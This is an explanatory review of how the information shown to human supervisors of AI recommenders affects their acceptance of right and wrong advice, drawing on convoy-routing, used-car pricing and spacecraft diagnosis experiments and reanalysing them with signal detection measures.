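# How the Information Given to a Human Supervisor Changes Reliance on an AI Recommender

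## What a supervisor can know, and what can go wrong

A human supervisor of an AI recommender accepts or rejects the actions the system proposes, and answers for the result. Researchers have studied this arrangement in medicine, aviation, nuclear power, driving and, most of all, military operations. Designers can show the supervisor more or less about the situation, the recommender's reasons and the evidence for those reasons. This information affects how often the supervisor catches bad advice, though not always in the direction the designers intended.

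A supervisor is travelling with a convoy of three vehicles along a planned road when a map icon marks a possible hazard ahead and the recommender proposes a detour. The supervisor can accept the detour or stay on the road. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) built two simulator experiments around this choice at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Their recommender, RoboLeader, made eighteen proposals to each participant, twelve of them right and six wrong. A proposal was wrong when the hazard had cleared and the original road was safe, which participants could learn from their commander's messages.

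### The four outcomes

The decision can end in four ways, because the advice is right or wrong and the supervisor accepts or rejects it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, give each outcome two names, one from research on how people use automation and one from signal detection theory, a framework for analysing yes-or-no judgements. They also list a fifth case, in which a person rejects wrong advice but replaces it with a bad plan of their own. That cannot happen in the detour example, because rejecting the detour means staying on the road.

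How often each outcome occurs depends on the people and the system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the asking prices in a set of listings were reasonable. Each participant saw verdicts from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, and the experimenters chose the listings so that exactly three quarters of the verdicts were right. The last column of the table gives the results across all versions of the display.

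| Advice | Supervisor's choice | Outcome | Other names | Share of car-price decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right acceptance | Proper use; hit | 54.2% |
| Right | Rejects | Wrong rejection | Disuse; miss | 20.8% |
| Wrong | Accepts | Wrong acceptance | Misuse; false alarm | 15.3% |
| Wrong | Rejects | Right rejection | Proper disuse; correct rejection | 9.7% |

Participants were right in about 64% of these decisions. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the listing would have been right in 75% and caught none of the errors. The total score is therefore a poor measure of supervision. It can rise because people get better at spotting wrong advice, or merely because they accept more advice of any kind from a system that is usually right.

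Reliance means acting on the recommender's advice. Overreliance means acting on advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, uses these definitions and separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A supervisor who distrusts a system may still take a detour it proposes if they have no time to check. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), definitions across disciplines agree that overreliance is typically unintentional.

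*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which overreliance occurs only when a person's own first decision was right and the person abandons it for wrong advice. By this definition, a supervisor who would have taken the needless detour anyway has not over-relied. The convoy participants recorded no decision before the proposal appeared, so the data cannot separate those whom the advice misled from those who would have made the same mistake unaided.

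The two errors can also differ greatly in the harm they cause. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose. Wrong acceptance is clearly the worse error there, but wrong rejection is arguably worse in the convoy task. In their first experiment, Wright and colleagues told participants that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original one, so a wrong acceptance led to a needless diversion, while a wrong rejection sent the convoy towards a real hazard. The overall score counted the two errors equally, although a supervisor who leaned towards accepting might simply have been cautious.

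### Three kinds of information

"More information" can mean several things for the person deciding on the detour. Task information consists of facts about the situation that are available whatever the recommender proposes, such as the hazard icon or a message from the commander that the road is clear. Reasoning information is the recommender's explanation of why it proposes the detour, for example that there is dense fog on the planned road. Report age is how long ago the recommender received the information behind its advice, which could be one, four or six hours in the convoy experiments. It is one kind of information about the quality of evidence, as is the reliability of a sensor or a source.

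Outside reports, the recommender's reasons, and the age of its information affect a supervisor's decision in different ways. Suppose the recommender proposes a detour because of fog, but the commander has reported that the fog is gone. The commander's message alone is enough to justify staying on the road. If the recommender also gives its reason, the supervisor can compare it with the message and see that the advice rests on a condition that no longer holds. The reason shows the supervisor which fact to check, though it adds no independent evidence about the weather. If the supervisor also learns that the recommender received its fog report an hour ago, they have to work out whether the commander's message is newer. A fog report that looks recent may make the detour seem wise after all.

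Report age also needs interpretation, which the other two mostly do not. Fog reported six hours ago has quite possibly lifted, but a roadside bomb reported six hours ago may well still be there, so the supervisor has to know how long such things tend to last. A designer can do some of this interpretation in advance. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which the display converted the age of information and the quality of sensing into colours, from green for a fully reliable source to red for a deteriorated one. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less among people with this display than among people who had the same decision aid without it.

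Experiments with language models confirm that the kind of information added to a recommendation affects reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers, some of them wrong. They varied whether the answers included an explanation (supporting details) and whether they included clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced it on wrong ones. Plausibly, this is because a source points people to information outside the model, which is closer to task information, while an explanation comes from the same system whose answer is in doubt.

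### Failures of checking and levels of awareness

Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation warrants. A supervisor who accepts the detour without looking at the commander's message is complacent. Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the other available evidence justifies. A supervisor who reads that the road is clear, has no reason to doubt the message, and takes the detour anyway shows automation bias. Because complacency, automation bias and misreading the map all lead to the same wrong acceptance, researchers dispute how well the number of wrong acceptances measures complacency.

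Too little monitoring can also produce errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation raised no alert. The detour decision begins with a proposal, so it can reveal only errors of commission, in which a person follows automated advice despite signs that it is wrong.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in the 1990s, and the detour has an example of each:

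- Level 1 is perceiving what is present, such as noticing the hazard icon and the commander's message.
- Level 2 is understanding what it means, in this case that the message cancels the icon.
- Level 3 is projecting what will happen, here that the convoy can pass safely along the original road.

Wright and colleagues tested all three levels during the simulated missions. For example, they asked participants how many dump trucks they had passed (level 1), which hazard their current route avoided (level 2) and how safe that route would be (level 3). In Endsley's account the levels build on one another, so a supervisor who has not seen the message cannot understand how it relates to the icon or use it to make a sound forecast.

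### Transparency and its levels

Transparency is how far a display lets the supervisor understand a recommender's aims, reasons and expected results. Research on supervision needs this "seeing-into" sense of the word, in which the machine's workings are visible. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) points out that engineers also use the word in nearly the opposite sense. In this "seeing-through" sense, a remotely controlled robot is transparent when its operator can forget the machinery and feel present at the scene.

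The more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in when the system fails. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this the automation conundrum. It is an argument for making recommenders transparent, because a supervisor who can see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next should be better able to judge when to take over.

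Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a model that has guided much of the later work, including the convoy experiments. The model sorts the information a display can give about a recommender into three levels. Level 1 covers the recommender's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the detour, these include the aim of getting the convoy through safely and the alternative road drawn on the map. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints it accounts for, such as the fog or a limit on fuel. Level 3 covers projections of what will follow from the detour, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain that forecast is.

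Chen and colleagues modeled the transparency levels on Endsley's, but their levels classify information about the recommender, while hers describe a person's knowledge of the whole situation. The transparency levels also don't have to build on one another. A supervisor in a hurry may decide well enough from the proposed action and its projected result, without an account of the reasoning.

Neither task information nor report age fits neatly into this scheme. A message from the commander is about the road and would be just as useful without a recommender. Wright and colleagues treated report age as an addition to the reasoning at level 2, but Chen and colleagues list reliability and likelihood of error among the things a display should convey at level 3. This matters because two displays with the same nominal level of transparency can give a supervisor quite different information.

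There is some evidence that showing all three levels improves awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports an experiment in which people watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display covered all three levels than when it covered only the first two, and they reported no greater workload. Marking the uncertainty of the robot's information brought no further benefit.

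### When an addition makes errors harder to catch

Chen and colleagues argued that a supervisor who can see how a recommender works will trust it as much as it deserves, and will therefore use it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Transparency should then lower trust in an unreliable system. If they are correct, added information should reduce wrong acceptances, or at worst leave them unchanged while giving the supervisor more to read.

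Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found that giving people information about a system tended to improve their situation awareness and performance, including in tasks where they respond to the system's proposals. Whether people benefited, and by how much, varied with the task, the type of system and how designers built the information into the display.

Supervisors sometimes accept more bad recommendations when they are given more information, as happened in the first convoy experiment. Participants who saw only the proposals wrongly accepted an average of 3.25 of the six bad detours. Those who also saw the recommender's reasons accepted 1.14, and those who saw both the reasons and the report age accepted 2.65. Adding the reasons reduced wrong acceptances, as the transparency model predicts, but most of that improvement disappeared in the group that also saw the report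 age, even though that information was true and relevant.

The used-car experiment shows something similar in a current AI system. Mishra and colleagues showed all participants the model's overall verdict, and showed half of them two separate assessments as well, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications. They expected this to help people decide when to doubt the verdict. Participants who saw the separate assessments accepted right advice more often than those who didn't (74.7% vs. 69.8%), but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% vs. 41.9%).

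Overall accuracy still rose by about two percentage points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. It rose because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the fuller display led people to accept more additional correct recommendations than incorrect ones. If the model had been right only half the time and people had responded the same way, the fuller display would have slightly lowered their accuracy.

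## Better judgement or a changed readiness to accept

A supervisor who rejects every proposal makes no wrong acceptances. In the convoy task, this person would avoid all six needless detours but send the convoy towards twelve real hazards. Counting only wrong acceptances would give them a perfect score. A fall in wrong acceptances can therefore mean either that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong or that they have become more reluctant to accept any advice.

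### Measuring the two separately

Signal detection theory separates better judgement from a changed readiness to accept. It assumes that each proposal gives the supervisor an impression of how sound it is, and that the supervisor accepts when the impression exceeds a threshold. Right proposals make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong proposals look better than some right ones. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong proposals make. Acceptance tendency, written c, is the height of the threshold.

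Both can be worked out from two numbers. H is the share of right advice that the supervisor accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however much advice they accept. A person with a negative c leans towards accepting advice, and one with a positive c leans towards rejecting it.

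Suppose one supervisor accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, while another accepts 50% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. The second accepts about a third as much wrong advice as the first. Yet both have a d′ of 1 and differ only in c, which is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

In the used-car experiment, for example, seeing the model's separate assessments as well as its overall verdict made people readier to accept the verdict but no better at judging it. The percentages that Mishra and colleagues reported give a d′ of 0.31 and a c of −0.36 for people who saw only the verdict, and a d′ of 0.30 and a c of −0.51 for those who also saw the assessments.

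### The convoy results

Wright and colleagues calculated d′ for a side task, in which participants watched for hostile targets around the vehicles, but not for the route decisions. The values in the table are new calculations from their group averages. For example, participants who saw reasons in the first experiment accepted 90.8% of right proposals and 19.0% of wrong ones. The z values of these rates are 1.33 and −0.88, so d′ is 2.21 and c is −0.23.

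In the second experiment, the map showed possible hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the planned road. This gave participants more information about the task, whatever explanation came with the recommendation.

| Experiment and display | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no reasons | 92.9% | 54.2% | 1.36 | −0.79 |
| 1: reasons | 90.8% | 19.0% | 2.21 | −0.23 |
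| 1: reasons and report age | 93.8% | 44.2% | 1.68 | −0.69 |
| 2: no reasons | 68.8% | 16.7% | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| 2: reasons | 68.3% | 15.0% | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| 2: reasons and report age | 74.2% | 25.0% | 1.32 | 0.01 |

Among participants who saw no reasons, the extra task information mostly reduced willingness to accept detours, whether good or bad. Wrong acceptances fell from more than half of the bad detours to one in six, but participants in the second experiment also rejected almost a third of the good detours, compared with 7% in the first. The ability to tell good detours from bad ones, measured by d′, hardly changed.

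In the first experiment, participants who saw reasons accepted far fewer bad detours than those who did not, and almost as many good ones, so d′ rose sharply. This rise is the clearest sign of better judgement in either experiment. In the second experiment, reasons changed neither measure much.

Adding report age in the first experiment moved c most of the way back to its value without reasons. It also seems to have lowered discrimination, though how much depends on which averages are used. When Wright and colleagues compared their two experiments, they gave different averages for some of the same groups, including fewer wrong rejections in the first experiment. Those averages give d′ values of 1.43, 2.29 and 2.05 for the first three rows of the table, and c values of −0.82, −0.28 and −0.88. On these figures, report age mainly made people readier to accept and reduced their discrimination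 only slightly.

The averages used for the table are probably a better guide than the alternative ones, because they come closer to the number of errors made by participants who saw report age. This group made 14.70 right decisions out of 18, which leaves 3.30 errors. The table's averages add up to 3.40 errors for the group, and the alternative averages add up to 2.99.

### What the group averages hide

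A group's average may not describe most of its members. In the first experiment, six of the twenty participants who saw no reasons accepted all six bad detours. They made 36 of the group's 65 wrong acceptances, and the other fourteen made about two each.

The group that saw report age was even more divided. Two of its members accepted every bad detour, but six made no errors of any kind, as many as in that experiment's other two groups combined. Report age therefore did not confuse everyone, whatever its effect on the average.

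Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging the results would be better, but with only six wrong proposals, many people accept none or all of them, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Calculating d′ from group averages avoids this problem, but when members differ in how readily they accept, it tends to understate how well a typical member tells right proposals from wrong ones.

The differences in the table also may not be statistically significant. In the first experiment, the difference in total score between participants who saw only reasons and those who also saw report age could easily be due to chance. In the second, Wright and colleagues found no significant differences between the three displays in either kind of error.

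The evidence for a contrast between the two experiments is stronger. Among participants who saw no reasons, the fall in wrong acceptances and the rise in wrong rejections were both too large to attribute to chance. However, participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other, so some of the contrast could come from differences between the participants in each.

### Similar scores from opposite habits

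Participants who saw no reasons accepted about 14.4 proposals in the first experiment and 9.3 in the second. Twelve proposals were right, so the first group accepted too many and the second too few. Even so, the difference between their total scores, 14.10 and 13.20, was not statistically significant.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how many recommendations a person accepts from how well the person picks which ones to accept. Suppose a recommender makes ten recommendations, seven of them right. One person accepts only three, all of them right, and so catches every error but also rejects four right ones. Another accepts nine, including all three wrong ones, and rejects one that was right. Both make six correct decisions out of ten.

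As with the used cars, a score can also rise just because people accept more advice. With the same recommender, a person who accepts half of the advice at random can expect to be right 50% of the time. Accepting seven in ten recommendations at random raises this to 58%, and accepting all of them raises it to 70%.

Schoeffer and colleagues applied this distinction to earlier experiments. In one of their own experiments, people accepted 56.5% of the recommendations when explanations highlighted gendered features, 61.0% when explanations highlighted task-relevant features, and 59.6% when they saw no explanations. Neither kind of explanation made people better at identifying wrong recommendations.

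They also propose a measure of the quality of reliance that runs from 0, the worst accuracy possible for the number of recommendations a person accepted, to 1, the best possible. It shows how much room a person had to do better, but it is a poor substitute for d′ when people differ in how much they accept. If the recommender is right 70% of the time, someone who accepts half of its advice at random scores 0.5, and someone who accepts 90% of it at random scores 0.3. Neither can tell right advice from wrong, so d′ is zero for both.

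Luck also affects scores when there are few decisions. A person who accepts seven of the ten recommendations at random has about an 18% chance of beating the recommender's own accuracy, according to Schoeffer and colleagues. One good score over a short session is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor can spot errors.

### When a lean towards rejecting pays

A shift in c can be worthwhile even if d′ stays the same, depending on how harmful each type of error is. Among participants who saw no reasons, those in the second experiment made on average 2.25 fewer wrong acceptances and 2.90 more wrong rejections than those in the first. This exchange is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. The alternative averages give differences of 2.27 and 3.00, which have almost the same ratio.

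The trade-off was much worse for participants who saw reasons. Those in the second experiment made only 0.24 fewer wrong acceptances than those in the first, but 2.70 more wrong rejections. To justify that trade-off, a wrong acceptance would have to be more than eleven times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Reasons had already prevented most wrong acceptances in the first experiment, so the extra task information could prevent few more. This comparison is harder to interpret, though, because the reasons in the second experiment also stated how much weight the recommender gave each hazard. With report age added, the trade-off would break even if a wrong acceptance were about twice as harmful as a wrong rejection.

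The convoy task probably does not meet even the lowest of these ratios, because wrong rejection is arguably the worse error there. In the second experiment, though, the detour could have hazards of its own, which makes wrong acceptance more serious than in the first. A ratio well above 1.3 is easy to believe for the health worker who might give a patient the wrong dose.

The break-even point also depends on how often the recommender is wrong. If half of the proposals had been wrong and participants had still accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice, the shift among those who saw no reasons would have helped as long as a wrong acceptance did at least 0.64 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Rejecting more often helps more when the recommender is poor, because there are more errors to catch and less good advice to lose.

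For the same reason, a c of zero is not always ideal. It sets the bar for acceptance at the strength of impression that a right proposal and a wrong one are equally likely to make. The convoy task had twice as many right proposals as wrong ones, so a proposal that only just reached the bar would still be twice as likely to be right as wrong. Rejecting it would make sense only if accepting a wrong proposal did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

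If the two errors are equally serious, a supervisor with a d′ of 1.4 should aim for a c of about −0.5. By that standard, participants who saw no reasons were somewhat too ready to accept in the first experiment and somewhat too ready to reject in the second.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest the F-score, which is often used to evaluate classifiers, as another way to account for one kind of error being more harmful than the other. One version penalises accepting wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice. But the F-score does not directly count right rejections. A person who accepts everything from a recommender that is right 70% of the time still scores 82% on the evenly weighted version. For judging supervisors, it seems clearer to report both error counts and state the relative weight of the two errors at which one display becomes better than another.

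### Do extra facts supply reasons to reject?

In their second experiment, Wright and colleagues found that participants leaned towards rejecting the recommender's suggestion. They think participants were deciding whether to reject the suggestion more than choosing between two roads, and that facts about the detour gave them reasons to reject it. They cite the psychologist Eldar Shafir in support.

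Shafir's *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) compared "enriched" options, which have more good and more bad features, with plainer ones. The enriched option tended to be chosen and rejected more often. In one problem, people decided which of two parents should have sole custody of a child. When asked which parent to award custody to, 64% picked the enriched parent, and when asked which parent to deny custody, 55% picked the same one. These figures would add up to about 100% if the wording of the question made no difference, but they add up to 119%. Shafir proposed that people give more weight to good features when choosing and to bad features when rejecting.

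Many Labs 2, a large replication project, later repeated the custody problem and did not find the effect. Shafir replied that the project had tested only one of the eight original problems and had not varied the order of the options, and that social change might have altered what the parents' descriptions meant to people.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, then gave all eight problems to 1,026 people. Two problems, both about lotteries, showed Shafir's effect. Two others showed the opposite, and four showed no effect, including the custody problem, where the two figures totaled 101.8%. The average effect across all eight was practically zero.

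The results fitted a rival theory by the psychologist Douglas Wedell better. Wedell proposed that people feel a greater need to justify themselves when choosing than when rejecting, and that this exaggerates any difference they already see between the options. An enriched option would then do better under choosing than under rejecting if people like it overall, and worse if they dislike it. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not consider Shafir's account refuted. Their participants answered all eight problems online, while Shafir's had answered two or three on paper, with unrelated tasks in between. But the effect is clearly too unreliable to be a strong explanation of the convoy results.

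The explanation also fits the convoy experiments poorly. Shafir compared people who had to choose an option with people who had to reject one, whereas both convoy experiments asked all participants the same question. Shafir's enriched options also had more good features as well as more bad ones, while the icons on the detour marked only possible hazards. Two possible hazards are an ordinary reason to avoid a road, so explaining why people avoided it doesn't require a special psychology of rejection.

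Wright and colleagues warn that their comparison is uneven. Participants in both experiments had one piece of information about the planned road, but those in the first had none about the detour, while those in the second had two. The experiments therefore compare having no information about the detour with having some, all of it unfavourable. An experiment that sometimes gave participants favourable information about the detour could test whether the amount of information leads people to reject it, or only its content.

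## Telling complacency from honest error and justified reliance

A supervisor who takes a needless detour may have ignored the commander's message, misread it, or understood it and still judged the detour the better choice. Only the first is clearly complacency. Wright and colleagues still used wrong acceptances as their main measure of complacency in the convoy experiments. They knew that some would be simple mistakes, so they also measured decision time, from the recommender's alert to the supervisor's choice.

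Getting from "this person accepted wrong advice" to "this person was complacent" takes four steps:

1. The person had information showing that the advice was wrong.
2. The person did not check that information.
3. The situation warranted checking it.
4. The person would have checked it without a recommender to rely on.

The convoy experiments give reasonable support only to step 1. All participants received the commander's messages, and before the missions they had to show that they knew the icons and could do every task without help. But some participants may never have read the relevant message, because a new message arrived about every thirty seconds, some messages were for other units, and participants were also watching camera feeds for hostile targets.

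Direct evidence for step 2 is missing. Wright and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements, which could have shown whether someone looked at the commander's message before accepting a particular detour. But they used the recordings to measure workload and reported only pupil size and the number and length of fixations, averaged over whole missions.

The experiments cannot test step 4, because nobody chose routes without the recommender. Participants who missed a message while searching for targets might have missed it even without the recommender. In the second experiment, people with a smaller working memory capacity wrongly accepted more recommendations, which suggests that some were struggling to keep up.

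Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, designed to measure their potential for complacency. In the first experiment, the scores had no significant relation to how many bad detours people rejected. In the second, people with high scores made worse route decisions, but they also rejected more good detours than people with low scores. Rejecting good advice is not a sign of over-reliance, so the questionnaire may have measured something broader than complacency.

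### How much checking is enough

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both come largely from how people allocate attention. Someone who has several things to do and a system that usually works will tend to move attention away from whatever the system handles. How far this goes depends on the person, the situation and the system, and it changes with experience. Each time unchecked advice turns out to be right, the person has less reason to check the next piece, while a failure makes checking seem worthwhile again.

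Moving attention away from a reliable system is often sensible, though. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, had raised this objection in 2000. A supervisor cannot look everywhere at once, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults. A missed fault therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out the best amount of checking, which Moray and Inagaki called "eutactic", and show that the person did less.

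Their argument also means that counting errors won't reveal all complacency. A supervisor who never checks anything is complacent if the situation calls for checks, but accepts no wrong advice as long as the recommender happens to be right.

### People who checked and still followed wrong advice

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) could test more of the four steps in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Their participants were engineering students supervising a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, a recommender proposed a diagnosis, and the participant decided which repair to order. Each reading that could confirm or contradict the diagnosis was hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the experimenters had a record of every check. Following Moray and Inagaki, they had also worked out which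 checks each diagnosis required.

The experimenters told participants that the recommender was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the first experiment, it made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 people working with a recommender, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 people working without a recommender misdiagnosed the same fault. The readings were therefore clear enough for most people to diagnose the fault, and most of the errors would probably not have happened without the recommender.

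Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had skipped at least one. A researcher who assumed that everyone who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely would have been wrong about most of them.

The record of checks also shows why a standard matters. As the session went on, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful for checking a diagnosis, but the ones they dropped were unnecessary. They still opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, slightly below the standard, with no significant decline. The drop in useful readings alone would have wrongly suggested that they were becoming complacent.

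The people who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the recommender was right, but those who followed it spent no longer than usual. The two groups had not differed before the failure, so those who caught the error probably took longer because they noticed the contradiction, not because they were generally more careful. Manzey and colleagues suggested that those who missed it kept opening the readings out of routine but had stopped paying attention to the contents.

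A second experiment, with 88 students, examined this idea. At the end of the session, each participant received a wrong diagnosis. As soon as they accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what they had checked and what the readings had been. Eleven people had followed the diagnosis, six after incomplete checks and five after complete ones. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of the four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have matched the diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fifth person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but could not give a clear reason for following it. Only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall everything they needed to.

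This is good evidence that people can check a reading without paying attention to it, although it comes from very few people. A click proves only that a reading was on the screen, not that anyone looked at it. Memory errors may also have contributed, because someone who has just accepted a diagnosis that implies a normal nitrogen flow might remember the flow as normal even after reading it correctly.

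Whether these people were complacent depends on what counts as checking. Moray and Inagaki judge checking by which sources a person looks at and how often, and by that standard these people had done enough. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, they had withdrawn attention from the task, so their error is closely related to complacency. The difference matters in practice because a rule that supervisors must open every relevant reading would not have helped people who had already done so.

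The second experiment also tested the effect of experience. Half of the participants had seen the recommender fail once near the start of the session. Two of these 44 people followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen a failure. Those who had seen a failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4% vs. 92.0%), which suggests that failures make people check more. The experiment found little evidence that repeated success gradually leads people into error. Six of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones in a row, and five of 44 did so after twenty.

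### When the detour is at least as safe

The first convoy experiment creates a harder case because its instructions said the detour was at least as safe as the planned road. Suppose the commander reports that the fog on the planned road has cleared. The planned road is now safe, but according to the instructions, so is the detour. Accepting the detour cannot put the convoy in more danger, whatever the message says, so a supervisor who cares only about safety does best not to check at all.

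Some of the eight participants who accepted every bad detour may have reasoned in this way. But safety was not the only criterion. Participants were also supposed to reject detours that were no longer necessary, which would waste time and fuel in a real convoy. Most participants who saw the recommender's reasons seem to have understood this. They had the same assurance about the detour, but accepted only about one bad detour in five. The assurance alone therefore cannot explain why participants who saw no reasons accepted more than half.

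It may explain the difference in combination with the missing reasons. A participant who sees only a proposal may wonder whether the recommender has information about another hazard on the planned road. If the detour is safe, taking it is a sensible precaution. Once the recommender gives fog as its reason, and the commander has reported that the fog is gone, the participant has much less to worry about. On this view, reasons reduced wrong acceptances by giving people grounds to overrule the recommender, not necessarily by making them less complacent.

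Wright and colleagues come close to this view when they write that people may defer to a recommender because they realise they know too little to overrule it. They also write that participants in the first experiment had no strong reason to reject the detour.

Accepting the detour was therefore not complacent in itself. A participant who read the message and took the detour as a precaution had good reason to rely on the instructions, even though the scoring counted this as an error. A participant who never looked at the messages was complacent only if avoiding a needless detour was worth the effort of reading them. The experiment did not record what participants read before each choice or how bad they thought a detour was, so the error count does not distinguish between these cases.

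### Decision time as a test

Wright and colleagues expected decisions to take longer when the display gave participants more to think about. If decision times stayed the same or fell, participants might be deliberating less, which could indicate complacency. The table gives the average decision times, in seconds, for the six wrong proposals. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from the analysis of that experiment alone and the second from the later comparison of both experiments.

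| Experiment and display | All wrong proposals | Right rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no reasons | 7.63 | 7.47 / 8.96 | 8.04 / 8.72 |
| 1: reasons | 7.20 | 7.49 | 6.09 |
| 1: reasons and report age | 7.89 | 8.14 | 7.90 / 8.94 |
| 2: no reasons | 11.14 | 10.84 / 11.15 | 12.17 |
| 2: reasons | 11.51 | 11.25 | 14.37 |
| 2: reasons and report age | 12.30 | 12.52 / 12.94 | 12.39 / 15.70 |

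With every display, participants in the second experiment took about 3.5 to 4.4 seconds longer over wrong proposals than those in the first. Times for right proposals also rose, from 7.55 to 10.65 seconds without reasons, from 7.66 to 13.03 with reasons, and from 8.07 to 12.12 with reasons and report age. All six increases are too large to attribute to chance.

According to the discussion of the results, however, participants who saw no reasons took no longer in the second experiment, so the extra task information alone did not lengthen decisions. This claim rests on the separate average times for right rejections and wrong acceptances, which come from fewer people. In the comparison of the experiments, the times vary so much that neither increase is statistically significant, but both would be significant with the figures from the separate analyses. The overall comparison is a better guide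 because it includes all forty participants who saw no reasons, and it shows a clear increase from 7.63 to 11.14 seconds.

Wright and colleagues also interpret the supposed lack of change in decision time in two opposite ways. In the results section, they take the drop in wrong acceptances, without any increase in decision time, as possible evidence that extra information reduces complacency. In the discussion, they suggest that the unchanged times may mean the extra information encouraged complacency.

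A similar problem affects the group that saw report age. The average time for wrong acceptances rose from 8.94 seconds in the first experiment to 15.70 in the second. This increase narrowly missed statistical significance, and the discussion treats it as no difference, which it takes as a possible sign that overworked participants became complacent. But a non-significant increase is not evidence that times stayed the same, especially with 14 people in one group and 12 in the other.

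The result may depend on one person. The separate analysis of the second experiment gives 12.39 seconds instead of 15.70, with much less variation. The two analyses would differ in this way if one participant's average had been about 48 seconds in one and 9 in the other. With the figures from the separate analyses, the increase between experiments is smaller, from 7.90 to 12.39 seconds, but statistically significant, so the supposed sign of complacency disappears.

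The separate analysis of the first experiment contains another discrepancy. It gives overall times for wrong proposals of 3.82, 2.96 and 3.41 seconds for the three displays, about half the times in the comparison. An average of the times for right rejections and wrong acceptances should fall between the two or very close, but these figures are far below both. The longer times in the table are much more plausible.

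Even accurate decision times would be hard to interpret. The clock starts at the alert, so the time does not include any checking done earlier. Someone who had already read the commander's message could reject a bad detour quickly because the answer was obvious. Slow decisions can come from careful thought, confusion or having more text to read, and the recommender's explanations were much longer in the second experiment. The simulation also paused from when participants acknowledged a proposal until they chose a route, so they could take their time without falling behind on other tasks.

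Speed can be a misleading sign of complacency. In the first experiment, participants who saw reasons took an average of 6.09 seconds when they wrongly accepted a recommendation, significantly less than the 8.04 seconds for participants who saw no reasons. Wright and colleagues consider this a possible sign of complacency. But the participants who saw reasons made the fewest wrong acceptances in that experiment, and elsewhere the same researchers describe them as more engaged and critical than the others.

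In the second experiment, participants who saw reasons took longer to wrongly accept a recommendation than to correctly reject one (14.37 vs. 11.25 seconds). The researchers attributed the wrong acceptances to poor judgement rather than complacency, although the difference in time was not significant. Participants who also saw report age took about the same time for both. The researchers interpreted this as possible complacency, even though an average of 12.39 seconds was longer than any in the first experiment.

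In both experiments, the same people tended to take longer over their wrong decisions than over their right ones. The difference was small in the first experiment and moderate in the second. If people mostly went wrong because they did not bother to think, their errors should have been faster. Difficulty or doubt better explains many of the errors, although this comparison combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, and a few participants could still have been complacent.

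### Separating caution from the quality of evidence

Evidence-accumulation models make better use of decision times because they analyse times and errors together. They assume that as a person takes in information, evidence for each answer builds up with some random variation until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. The height of the threshold represents the person's caution, and the rate of build-up represents how clearly the information they take in points to the right answer. The models also allow for the time it takes to read a message and press a button.

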